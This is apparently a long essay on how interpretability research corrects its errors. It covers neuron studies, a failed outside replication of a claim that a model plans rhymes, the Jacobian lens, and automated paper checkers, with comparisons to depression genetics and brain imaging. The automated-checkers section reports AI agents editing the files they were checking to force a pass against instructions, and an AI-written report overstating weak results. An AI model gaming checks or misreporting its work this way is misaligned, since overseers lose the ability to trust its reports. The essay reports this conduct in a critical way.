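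*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided more favourable evidence by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

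Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't replicate the 90%, because their measure wouldn't count a neuron that adds one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is readable but spread across them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons chosen to detect harmful text usually do so less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also fallen short in this comparison.

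All of these results come from models whose weights are public. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. Goodfire, which IBTimes UK reports was valued at $1.25 billion in February, also has a commercial interest in the answer, and that is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the labelling.

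### A correction that may need correcting

Either the 2020 account of the neuron was wrong, as Cammarata argues, or much of it survives and the 2026 essay is wrong. Someone counting errors would add one in either case, even though the two outcomes have opposite implications for whether neural networks are readable. They would also be assuming that corrections are final, but this one changed after 15 days. The dispute over steering suggests that some of the corrections to SAEs may be revised too.

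This episode gives the failure reading some support, whoever turns out to be right about the neuron. Researchers worked for years on tools to untangle neurons, but Cammarata says he had never taken even a few seconds to ask whether the most famous example was actually tangled. He then announced the reversal with an essay and a striking percentage, weeks before the technical evidence came out, much as earlier claims had been presented with striking pictures.

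What happened next fits the maturation reading better. Goodfire published a narrower claim and measurements that other people could check, and within three weeks an outside group had used the same 2.9% threshold on 22 other models. The narrower claim can also be proved wrong. If independent raters given fresh text find that most neurons have several unrelated roles even when they fire strongly, Tigges and colleagues are wrong, and they can't explain the result by pointing to weak activations.

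## Who finds the errors and how long it takes

Researchers took a median of three to four years to correct the claims in the table. Recent corrections came faster, but there are too few to show that the field has become better at catching its errors. How quickly others can check a claim also depends on what the original laboratory releases. In 2026, other researchers tested and improved one of Anthropic's methods within about three months. Anthropic's claim that a language model plans its rhymes in advance was still only partly testable after 18 months.

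### Lags from zero to seven years

Some claims built up over several years, so their lags are given as ranges. The claim that a neuron's top examples show its meaning has no clear starting date, so it is not included here.

| Claim | Date of claim | Correction | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2018 | 5 |
| Class-selective neurons | 2011–2017 | 2018 | 1–7 |
| Attention weights | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
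| Probe accuracy | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| LIME and SHAP | 2016–2017 | 2020 | 3–4 |
| Influence functions | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| The cat-and-car neuron | 2020 | 2026 | 6 |
| Locating facts in order to edit them | 2022 | 2023 | 1 |
| Subspace patching | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 1–2 |

The lags range from zero to seven years, with a median of four, when counted from the earliest date of each claim. Counting from the latest date gives a range of zero to six years and a median of three.

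The lags seem to be getting shorter. Counted from the earliest dates, the median lag was 4 years for the six claims from before 2018 and 1.5 years for the four claims since 2020. But recent claims haven't had time to show long lags, so a fairer comparison counts only corrections made within three years of each claim. That excludes five of the six older corrections and the cat-and-car neuron, leaving one older lag of three years and recent lags of zero, one and two years. The recent lags are still shorter, but this comparison has only four cases.

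This comparison still leaves out how many claims from each period went uncorrected for three years. The lags also depend on the year chosen as the start of each claim. Dating the claim about class-selective neurons from 2017 instead of 2011 cuts its lag from seven years to one.

### Authors, rivals, academics and machines

Original authors have the most to lose from a correction, but they know best where a claim was weak. Cammarata's essay on the cat-and-car neuron is the clearest example. His motives were probably mixed, since he got credit for candour and his company benefits if neurons are readable. Sameer Singh, who helped create LIME, later worked with Slack on the paper showing that LIME could be fooled.

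Rival laboratories need to know whether a method is worth adopting. A Google DeepMind team invested in sparse autoencoders after Anthropic made them popular, got negative results, and used those results to decide what to work on next. This motive is healthy because a laboratory that misjudges a method wastes its own time.

Academics and students found several of the best-known errors. Jain and Wallace were at Northeastern University when they criticised attention maps, and Hewitt and Liang were at Stanford when they tested probes by assigning random parts of speech to words. Such tests need little computing power, and researchers can publish a good paper by finding a flaw in a famous method.

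Automated agents are the newest source of corrections. They have no careers to protect, but their developers want to show that the agents work, and so far those developers have graded most of the agents' output themselves.

### The model that plans its rhymes

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which claims that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes ahead. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". It could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" before it starts the line and write towards it.

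Anthropic's researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes what the network's layers compute in terms of a few active features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these features and injected one for "green" at different positions in the text, one at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems.

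This is good evidence, because the intervention could easily have failed. But the model and the transcoder are both proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried the closest available check, running seven combinations of open models and open transcoders on a single consumer graphics card. The four models he used had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

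The shape of the curve reproduced. In all seven combinations, the intervention had an effect at one position and practically none elsewhere. But that position was right before the rhyme word (in one case, a step earlier), and intervening at the line break had no effect. Pushing a model towards "around" just before it picks a word shows only that the push works. Random features also had their largest effect at that point, though a far weaker one. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85, and stayed below 0.01 in the other five.

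Jacopin examined every active feature at the line breaks and did not find the planned-word features. Features that pointed to the coming rhyme were about as common there as in the middle of a line.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the last line break, intervened there, and let the models write the whole line. On one version of Gemma 2, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the effect lasted only for that word. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the poem's original rhyme.

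The intervention looked slightly successful by the measure Jacopin had registered in advance, because lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines just repeated "around". When he counted only lines without the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0, and he concludes that the intervention removes genuine rhymes. That conclusion is too strong, because only 17 of the 720 lines lacked the word after the intervention, compared with 715 before, so very few could have counted as genuine rhymes. It is safer to conclude only that there is no evidence of the intervention redirecting the rhyme.

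Jacopin's best test doesn't need a transcoder. He took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme, and copied the complete activations at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could explain. The test was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. So in Gemma, the activations at the line break don't seem to carry a plan for the rhyme. He could run the test only on Gemma because the Llama model rarely rhymed on poems of this form.

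### What the closed model hid

Missing details in Anthropic's paper made Jacopin's work harder. The paper doesn't state how strongly the researchers pushed the features, so Jacopin tried eight strengths, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination. The paper also gives no baseline probabilities, and it has interactive charts rather than tables of numbers. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one combination, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, though the probability was still only 0.009.

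The largest obstacle was finding the right features. Anthropic's researchers had traced back from the word the model wrote to the features that caused it. Jacopin had no tool that could do this for the open transcoders on his hardware, so he searched for features whose output points to rhyming words. This search tends to find features that make a model output a word immediately, and can miss features that represent a word the model will write later.

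Jacopin may have failed because small models don't plan, because his search missed the plan, or because Anthropic's finding is narrower than it looked. He fairly calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". Model size is the best guess, because Hanna and Ameisen reported in 2026 that they had reproduced rhyme planning in open Qwen3 models and that it grew stronger with scale. But Ameisen also co-wrote Anthropic's original paper, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

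If an outsider reproduces a claim about a closed model on an open one, the claim gains support, but if she fails, its defenders can always point to the difference between the models. The claim can therefore gain confirmations for years and be almost impossible to refute. Publishing the strengths, the baselines and the numbers behind the charts would help a lot, and Anthropic could do this without releasing the model.

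Outside checkers make mistakes too. An earlier paper by Jacopin described a similar experiment as a replication of Anthropic's result, although its effective position was also the one just before the rhyme. His code also read activations from the wrong place in the network. It showed three rhyme features as active, at 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but all three were exactly zero once the error was fixed. The earlier paper therefore did not independently confirm Anthropic's result.

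### Three months of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in July 2026. It translates a model's activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step *W* to the activations *h* at some layer, as if that layer were the last. In simplified form, the logit lens ranks words by *Wh*, and the Jacobian lens ranks them by *WJh*. *J* is a table of numbers that describes how a small change at that layer alters the model's final activations, averaged over many texts and positions.

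Suppose a middle layer stores "basketball" in its second number, but the output step reads it from the first. The logit lens then misses it. The Jacobian lens finds it because the table *J* records that the second number at this layer affects the first number at the end.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who works for a competitor, to review the research publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives useful access to it. He also expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. A similar warning would have helped early users of sparse autoencoders.

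Anthropic also released reference code. *jspace lenses*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for five open models. In August, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gave a mathematical explanation of why averaging works and proposed a way to improve the lens.

The original lens often produced junk in early layers, even when there was something to read. The forum post *R-lens* changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. In the sentence "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the new lens shows "basketball" at the word "Jordan" by layer 4, while the original doesn't show it until layer 20. For the misspelling "aganst", the new lens shows "against" at layer 4, and the original never does. In nearly all the models tested, removing the directions the new lens identifies also damaged the model's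 answers more than removing those from the original, so the extra words aren't just more readable junk. The new lens had no advantage on the smallest models.

By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had published a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position in the training texts equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate *J* for each, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, but ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

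These are improvements to a method rather than corrections of a false claim, and improvements are much more pleasant to publish. Their tests also use prompts for which the researchers already know which word should appear, so they measure what a lens misses better than how often an unexpected word is wrong. There is little evidence on these false positives beyond a comment under *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The commenter tested the original lens as a detector of hidden behaviour. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, so the lens did not win by the margin the commenter had set in advance.

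Even beginners could check results. *J-Lens*, a forum post by a self-described beginner with an old Mac and AI-written code, reports a failed replication. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers, and on GPT-2 medium at 22 of 23. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because GPT-2 is a tiny model on which the logit lens works unusually well. But the beginner did check that the code reduces to the logit lens when it should. One modified version seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but inspecting its output showed that it predicted little except commas, spaces and other filler. Anyone with a laptop can repeat this test and find its errors, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for the results on how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes.

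### Automated checkers

Most reviewers read a paper without running its code. The number of papers makes this worse, since submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a paper and run its code. They check whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run gives the same numbers, and whether the finding extends to new models or data.

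The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 10 by humans and 20 by AI agents. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could not run the code. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found and reported 51 that they had not. If all 138 problems are real, MechEvalAgent found 86% of them and the experts found 63%.

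Some of the problems were in published human work. The code for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the scripts for two of its reported experiments, and a notebook for a paper on how models represent beliefs would not open. Such faults keep other people from checking a finding, though they don't show that it is false.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They had three attempts at each piece of research, and a check counted as failed if any attempt failed it. This rule catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. If each attempt had a hypothetical 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound result, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts would do so is 14%. Three of the paper's own authors served as the human experts, and only one of them judged each piece, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

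In early runs, the agents sometimes edited the files they were checking in order to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade this. Stricter controls mostly stopped it. Some of the AI-written research was also untrustworthy. One report concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the original performance. Agents will therefore introduce errors as well as find them.

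In August, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) described an AI system that received only the central claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design and run its own test of the claim. Human experts gave the system 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were well above those of two other AI systems, but on papers about safety it scored only 67.4%.

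These scores measure the quality of the tests, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the claims were true. The grading also depends on whether a conclusion agrees with the original paper or, if it doesn't, whether the system gives a plausible reason. This is sensible when the papers are probably right, but it puts an extra burden on a system that correctly refutes one. The system may also favour a famous result because its underlying language model was trained on it. Bai and colleagues raise this concern about replications by AI agents. A better test would mix true claims with equally convincing false ones and count how often the system tells them apart.

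Automated checking should still shorten the time it takes to find errors. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check AI-written research and about an hour for a human-written project, while the experts needed more than three hours for many of the human-written ones. Testing whether a method also works on random weights is the kind of routine job that people skip. But an agent outside Anthropic faces the same obstacle as Jacopin, because it can't run a model it doesn't have access to.

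### What correctors gain

Jacopin submitted an earlier version of his study to BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models that had a special track for reproducibility in 2026. That version used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and presented improvisation as a finding. The reviewers' questions led to the larger experiment, the discovery that the injected word simply opens the line, and the more modest conclusion.

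Researchers can publish corrections faster on online forums. DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders appeared as a forum post, as did the beginner's failed replication on GPT-2. Researchers can post null results that journal editors might find dull, and experts may respond within days. But posts don't have to be reviewed before they appear, and they count for less on an academic CV.

Public attention mostly goes to surprises. Newspapers covered Cammarata's essay, but Jacopin's conclusion, that an effect found in a large model doesn't appear in small ones, is much less exciting. Outsiders therefore have much more reason to attack famous claims than to work out how widely an ordinary claim holds.

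In other sciences, errors can go unexposed for a long time. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), John Ioannidis argued that correction happens only where people make the effort to replicate findings, and do so without bias. Replications can also be wrong, rejecting a true finding or confirming a false one. If nobody tries to replicate findings, false ones remain in the literature alongside true ones. He thought that in several fields, including many areas of psychology, unexposed false findings might make up most of the evidence.

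Rhyme planning shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. Jacopin's earlier paper seemed to confirm Anthropic's finding but didn't. If Claude 3.5 Haiku really does plan, readers who take his new paper as a refutation would be rejecting a true finding. Many other claims about closed models have had no outside replication.

Publishing a correction may also change very little. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy examined papers that large replication projects had retested, all from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower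 standards to more interesting results.

Nobody appears to have made the same count for interpretability, though it would be easy for the claims in the table of corrections. The correction to saliency maps probably did better than 12%, because it came with a test that researchers could run on their own methods and reviewers could ask for. The correction to fact-finding in language models is harder to judge, because editing still works and an author can cite the original method without claiming it shows where the fact is stored.

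## Genetics and brain imaging after waves of false findings

Researchers in psychiatric genetics and brain imaging published many false findings, and both fields recovered. Geneticists abandoned the method that had produced their errors and threw out most of its results. Brain imaging researchers kept their scanners and many of their maps, but had to give up some ambitious claims about individual people. The two cases show what recovery requires and how long it can take. They can't show how often troubled fields recover, because they were chosen as examples of fields that did.

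### The genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the variation in who becomes depressed. In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers picked a few *candidate genes* that seemed biologically relevant and compared them in depressed and healthy people. The favourite was SLC6A4, which helps transport the brain chemical serotonin. Some people carry a short version of one stretch of this gene, and early studies linked the short version to depression.

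Other groups often failed to replicate the link. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that the short version makes people more vulnerable to stressful events. That paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. The idea was reasonable, but it gave researchers many more combinations of genes and stresses to try.

Border, Johnson and colleagues explain why such studies couldn't work in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They cite a review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, in which the median sample was 345 people. The strongest single signal in a later study of about 480,000 people changes the odds of depression by a factor of only 1.044. Researchers need about 34,100 people to detect it 80% of the time at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05.

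Studies of 345 people would detect the effect about 6% of the time. They would also report an effect 5% of the time if there were none, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and is almost no evidence that the effect is real. About a fifth of the detections would point in the wrong direction.

In the same review, 96% of first reports had significant results, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Studies this small can't reach significance that often without selective reporting. A researcher who tests 20 independent combinations of gene, stress and symptom has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and is more likely to publish it than the null results.

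Meta-analyses of the published studies disagreed. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* recounts that meta-analyses of 5 and 14 studies found no interaction between the serotonin gene and stress, while a 2014 meta-analysis of 81 studies found one, with *p* = 0.0000009. Researchers then agreed on an analysis in advance, pooled the original data on 38,802 people, and did not find the interaction that Caspi had reported.

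Border and colleagues ran the largest test, with data from 621,214 people. They took the 18 genes that had appeared in at least ten papers on depression and preregistered their main analyses. Sixteen of the genes had an obvious variant to test, so they set the significance threshold at 0.05/16, or about 0.003. That is very lenient given that they ran up to 40 tests on each variant, and chance alone should have produced about two passes. One test passed, for an effect so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people.

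As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Comparing them with other genes is like testing an interpretability method on a random network, because both show what a method finds where there is no special reason to expect a result.

Border and colleagues used simulations to test an objection from defenders of candidate genes, that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. They found that they would still have detected effects large enough for small studies to find, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been random. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.655, and the serotonin gene did not detectably change that effect.

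### Five in 100 million

In 1996, before most of these studies appeared, Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed the remedy, which was to test variants across the whole genome with a threshold of *p* < 5 × 10⁻⁸, or five in 100 million. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that this threshold spreads the usual 5% risk of a false positive over a million independent tests (0.05/1,000,000). According to *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, the proposal responded to the many false positives from candidate-gene studies. Around 2000, the journal *Nature Genetics* also called for large samples and small *p*-values.

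The method first paid off on a large scale in 2007, when the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium studied several common diseases. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* sets out how the consortium chose its threshold. The odds that a significant result is real are

prior odds × power / α,

where power is the chance of detecting a real effect and α is the threshold. The consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 for any given variant and a power of 0.5. With α = 0.05, the odds are 0.0001, so researchers would make 10,000 false discoveries for every real one. With α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour. The consortium reported 21 associations at this threshold, and other researchers have replicated virtually all of them.

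Geneticists still had to agree on a significance threshold. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, called the question "somewhat unresolved" and estimated 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ from real genotypes. Other groups used different methods and also got values close to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which became the convention. They could converge because they were all estimating the number of effectively independent common variants in the human genome.

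*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a 2013 search for genetic association studies of depression returned more than 1,500 papers on almost 200 genes, but few findings were robust. By 2015, stricter genome-wide studies had largely replaced studies of candidate genes but still hadn't clearly identified any variants, according to *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*. These studies needed more participants. In 2018, *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* used 322,580 participants, found 17 locations in the genome that passed the threshold, and confirmed the direction of their effects in an independent sample. Researchers have since found dozens to hundreds of locations, each with a tiny effect.

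Depression genetics took more than 20 years to get from the proposed threshold to a solid set of findings. The old findings did not hold up, even in weaker form. Border and colleagues told the field to abandon the old hypotheses, except possibly the one about the gene DRD2, which was associated with depression in one of their samples but not the other.

Even that didn't stop everyone. Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, explains in CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019) that geneticists had known about the flaw for years while researchers in psychology and other fields kept publishing. In 2021, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* found no effect in a Pakistani sample but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail.

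This history complicates one test for telling a maturing field from a failing one, which is to look at what survives each correction. Someone who applied it to depression genetics in 2010 would have found almost nothing and might have written off the whole field, although only the candidate-gene work deserved it. Similarly, if most claims based on sparse autoencoders turn out to be worthless, that will discredit sparse autoencoders, but researchers could still replace them with something better.

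### From the dead salmon to 50,000 people

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a task and at rest, then colour in the voxels that differ. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains that a typical experiment involves more than 100,000 tests, so even at *p* < 0.001, noise alone can produce up to 100 apparently active voxels.

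In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a type of analysis common at the time found active voxels. The fix was a standard correction for the number of tests. But *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 fMRI studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

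Also in 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues criticised studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. They asked the researchers behind more than 50 papers how they had calculated the correlations. More than half had first picked the voxels that correlated strongly with the trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels, which is circular. Suppose a researcher scans 25 people and examines 10,000 independent voxels that have nothing to do with anxiety. About 15 of them will correlate with anxiety at 0.6 or more, positively or negatively, by chance. The average strength of the correlations in those 15 voxels must then exceed 0.6. In 25 new people, the average correlation in the same voxels would be close to zero.

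Corrections for multiple testing can themselves be wrong. One popular correction tests whether a cluster of neighbouring active voxels is larger than noise would produce. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) checked it on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses as if these people had been doing tasks, so any difference they found had to be false. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but for clusters it was as high as 70% in some settings. Tests of single voxels were, if anything, too cautious.

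*Cluster failure* went too far in saying that its findings called some 40,000 studies into question. In *Errata for Cluster failure*, Eklund and colleagues narrowed the claim to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replied that cluster tests fail only when the initial threshold for calling a voxel active is low. This defence tells researchers how to keep using the method, but it doesn't reduce the errors in studies that used low thresholds.

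Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) then tested how much results depend on the analyst. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions, and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, about 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on each question. The teams' underlying brain maps were often much more alike than their answers, so some of the disagreement came from how strong a signal they required before calling a region active. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) still describes the root causes of such differences as an open question.

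The most consequential correction concerned sample size. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used data from about 50,000 people to measure how strongly differences between brains correlate with differences in mental ability or psychiatric symptoms. In their main analysis, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, partly because scanning costs about $1,000 an hour. With so few participants, chance alone can shift a correlation by 0.52 in either direction, so two studies can easily reach opposite conclusions.

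Spisak, Bingel and Wager object that studies combining signals from many brain regions can produce replicable results with fewer people (*Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, 2023). Marek and colleagues had also found combined measures more robust. Neither group defends the old practice of correlating one brain region with one trait in 25 people.

### What a scan can tell one patient

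A correlation of 0.16 can matter to a scientist who studies populations, but it is almost useless for a patient. Someone who is above average on a brain measure that correlates with a trait at 0.16 has about a 55% chance of being above average on the trait, instead of 50%. Single genetic variants are no more useful for a patient. If someone's risk of depression is 15%, one copy of a variant that multiplies the odds by 1.044 raises it to 15.6%.

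Doctors routinely use MRI to find tumours and stroke damage, but they can't use it to diagnose depression. Marek and colleagues point out that MRI has produced well-replicated maps of which brain structures support which abilities, while mental health care has yet to see similar advances. The promise of an "MRI for AI" is appealing because MRI can find tumours, but a tendency to deceive is probably more like a psychiatric condition.

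The weak correlations in brain imaging come from comparing different people, each scanned briefly. Marek and colleagues exempt studies of lesions, interventions and changes within one person from their criticism, because effects there are larger. Interpretability has a major advantage because its researchers nearly always work in these ways. They can run one model a million times and switch off any part of it, so their main problem is unlikely to be too few observations.

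### A dead salmon made of random numbers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats Bennett's demonstration on a language model. It gives BERT random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looks for activations that indicate whether each review is positive. Without a correction for the number of tests, some activations correlate significantly with the reviewer's opinion. A probe also predicts the opinion better than chance.

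According to the paper, a standard correction would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy is a real effect. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" strongly suggests that the review is negative.

The paper therefore proposes to compare a trained network with many random ones. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

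*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiments used 100. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none scored significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the later layers were starting to score higher. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers scored significantly better than those on the random copies.

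This test shows that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT's layers infer opinions, the same problem that control tasks exposed in 2019. It doesn't rule out that BERT encodes some information about opinions.

A third experiment ended better for interpretability. Earlier research had found that language models represent where places are. The paper trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations of a small Pythia model, and from copies in which only the layers after the word embeddings (the numbers that first represent each word) were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly ahead by the end. So the model learns geography, but much of it is in the embeddings, and the later layers add less than a comparison with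 guessing would suggest. Large tests rarely left candidate genes for depression with this much support.

### Why a stricter threshold isn't enough

The paper's larger claim is that interpretability has a more fundamental problem than Bennett's salmon study, where the right correction removes the false positives. In a neural network, several incompatible explanations may fit all the data a researcher collects, however many inputs she tries. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*.

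The paper illustrates this with a tiny system. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit by setting everything outside her proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the output still matches. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all pass. If she prefers the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, she rejects "A and B together", the only complete answer, and has to choose arbitrarily between A and B.

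She needs a different experiment to find out. If she forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the real system outputs 1. The circuit "B alone" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, so only "A and B together" passes both tests.

The paper turns this into a general recipe that treats an explanation as a simplified model, which should predict how the network responds to interventions. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error,

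*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives),

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. They should also give a margin of uncertainty and compare their result with random networks.

This is good advice, and most of it takes little effort to follow. But the recipe doesn't stop a researcher from choosing questions that favour the explanation she prefers, as the paper acknowledges, and it isn't meant for exploratory work. The claim that the most common interpretability tasks are non-identifiable also needs more support than a two-part system and a collection of earlier failures, several of them in toy models. In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations, so it is hard to tell whether the ambiguity is permanent or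 researchers just haven't run the right experiment yet.

The diagnosis still seems right about verification, because a developer who has found only A can have a very low *p*-value and still not know about B, whatever significance threshold she uses.

### What interpretability shares with genetics

A genetic variant sits at a known position in the genome, so different laboratories can test the same one. Interpretability has such a fixed unit only within a single set of weights. Anyone who downloads an open model gets exactly the same neurons, but the next model has different ones, and even dictionaries trained on the same model can have different entries. An interpretability finding is therefore harder to carry over to a new model than a genetic finding is to another sample of people.

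Interpretability should do better than genetics at replication. Geneticists had to recruit hundreds of thousands of people, and they now routinely check their discoveries in a second sample. *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci*, a 2025 study, did so for every location that passed the threshold and for 45 that narrowly missed it. A researcher can often repeat an experiment on an open model in an afternoon with one computer, but interpretability has no general rule that a finding must hold up in a second model before anyone relies on it.

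Interpretability also lacks an agreed threshold, and researchers can't simply adopt the five in 100 million used in genetics. That number works because the human genome contains roughly a million independent common variants. Nobody can count the possible explanations of a network, because they include combinations of parts as well as single parts. As a partial substitute, researchers can use random networks to measure how often a particular method finds something that isn't there, without knowing how many explanations are possible. Geneticists have no equally easy way to make a genome in which nothing causes depression.

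Genetics also became reliable partly by asking an easier question. Candidate-gene researchers had wanted a mechanism from the start. A genome-wide study reports that a location in the genome is associated with depression, and usually doesn't establish which gene is responsible or what it does. Interpretability researchers could likewise claim only that an activation predicts a behaviour, and state the error rate on new data.

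## Parapsychology and the polygraph

Psychiatric genetics and brain imaging recovered from their false findings, but other fields have corrected themselves for decades without succeeding. Parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, adopted some strict controls before most psychologists did, yet they have never established that telepathy exists. Polygraph tests do detect lies better than chance, but researchers haven't made them accurate enough to find spies among ordinary employees. The polygraph is the closer parallel to interpretability, because safety researchers also want to catch deception.

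### Telepathy with ping-pong balls

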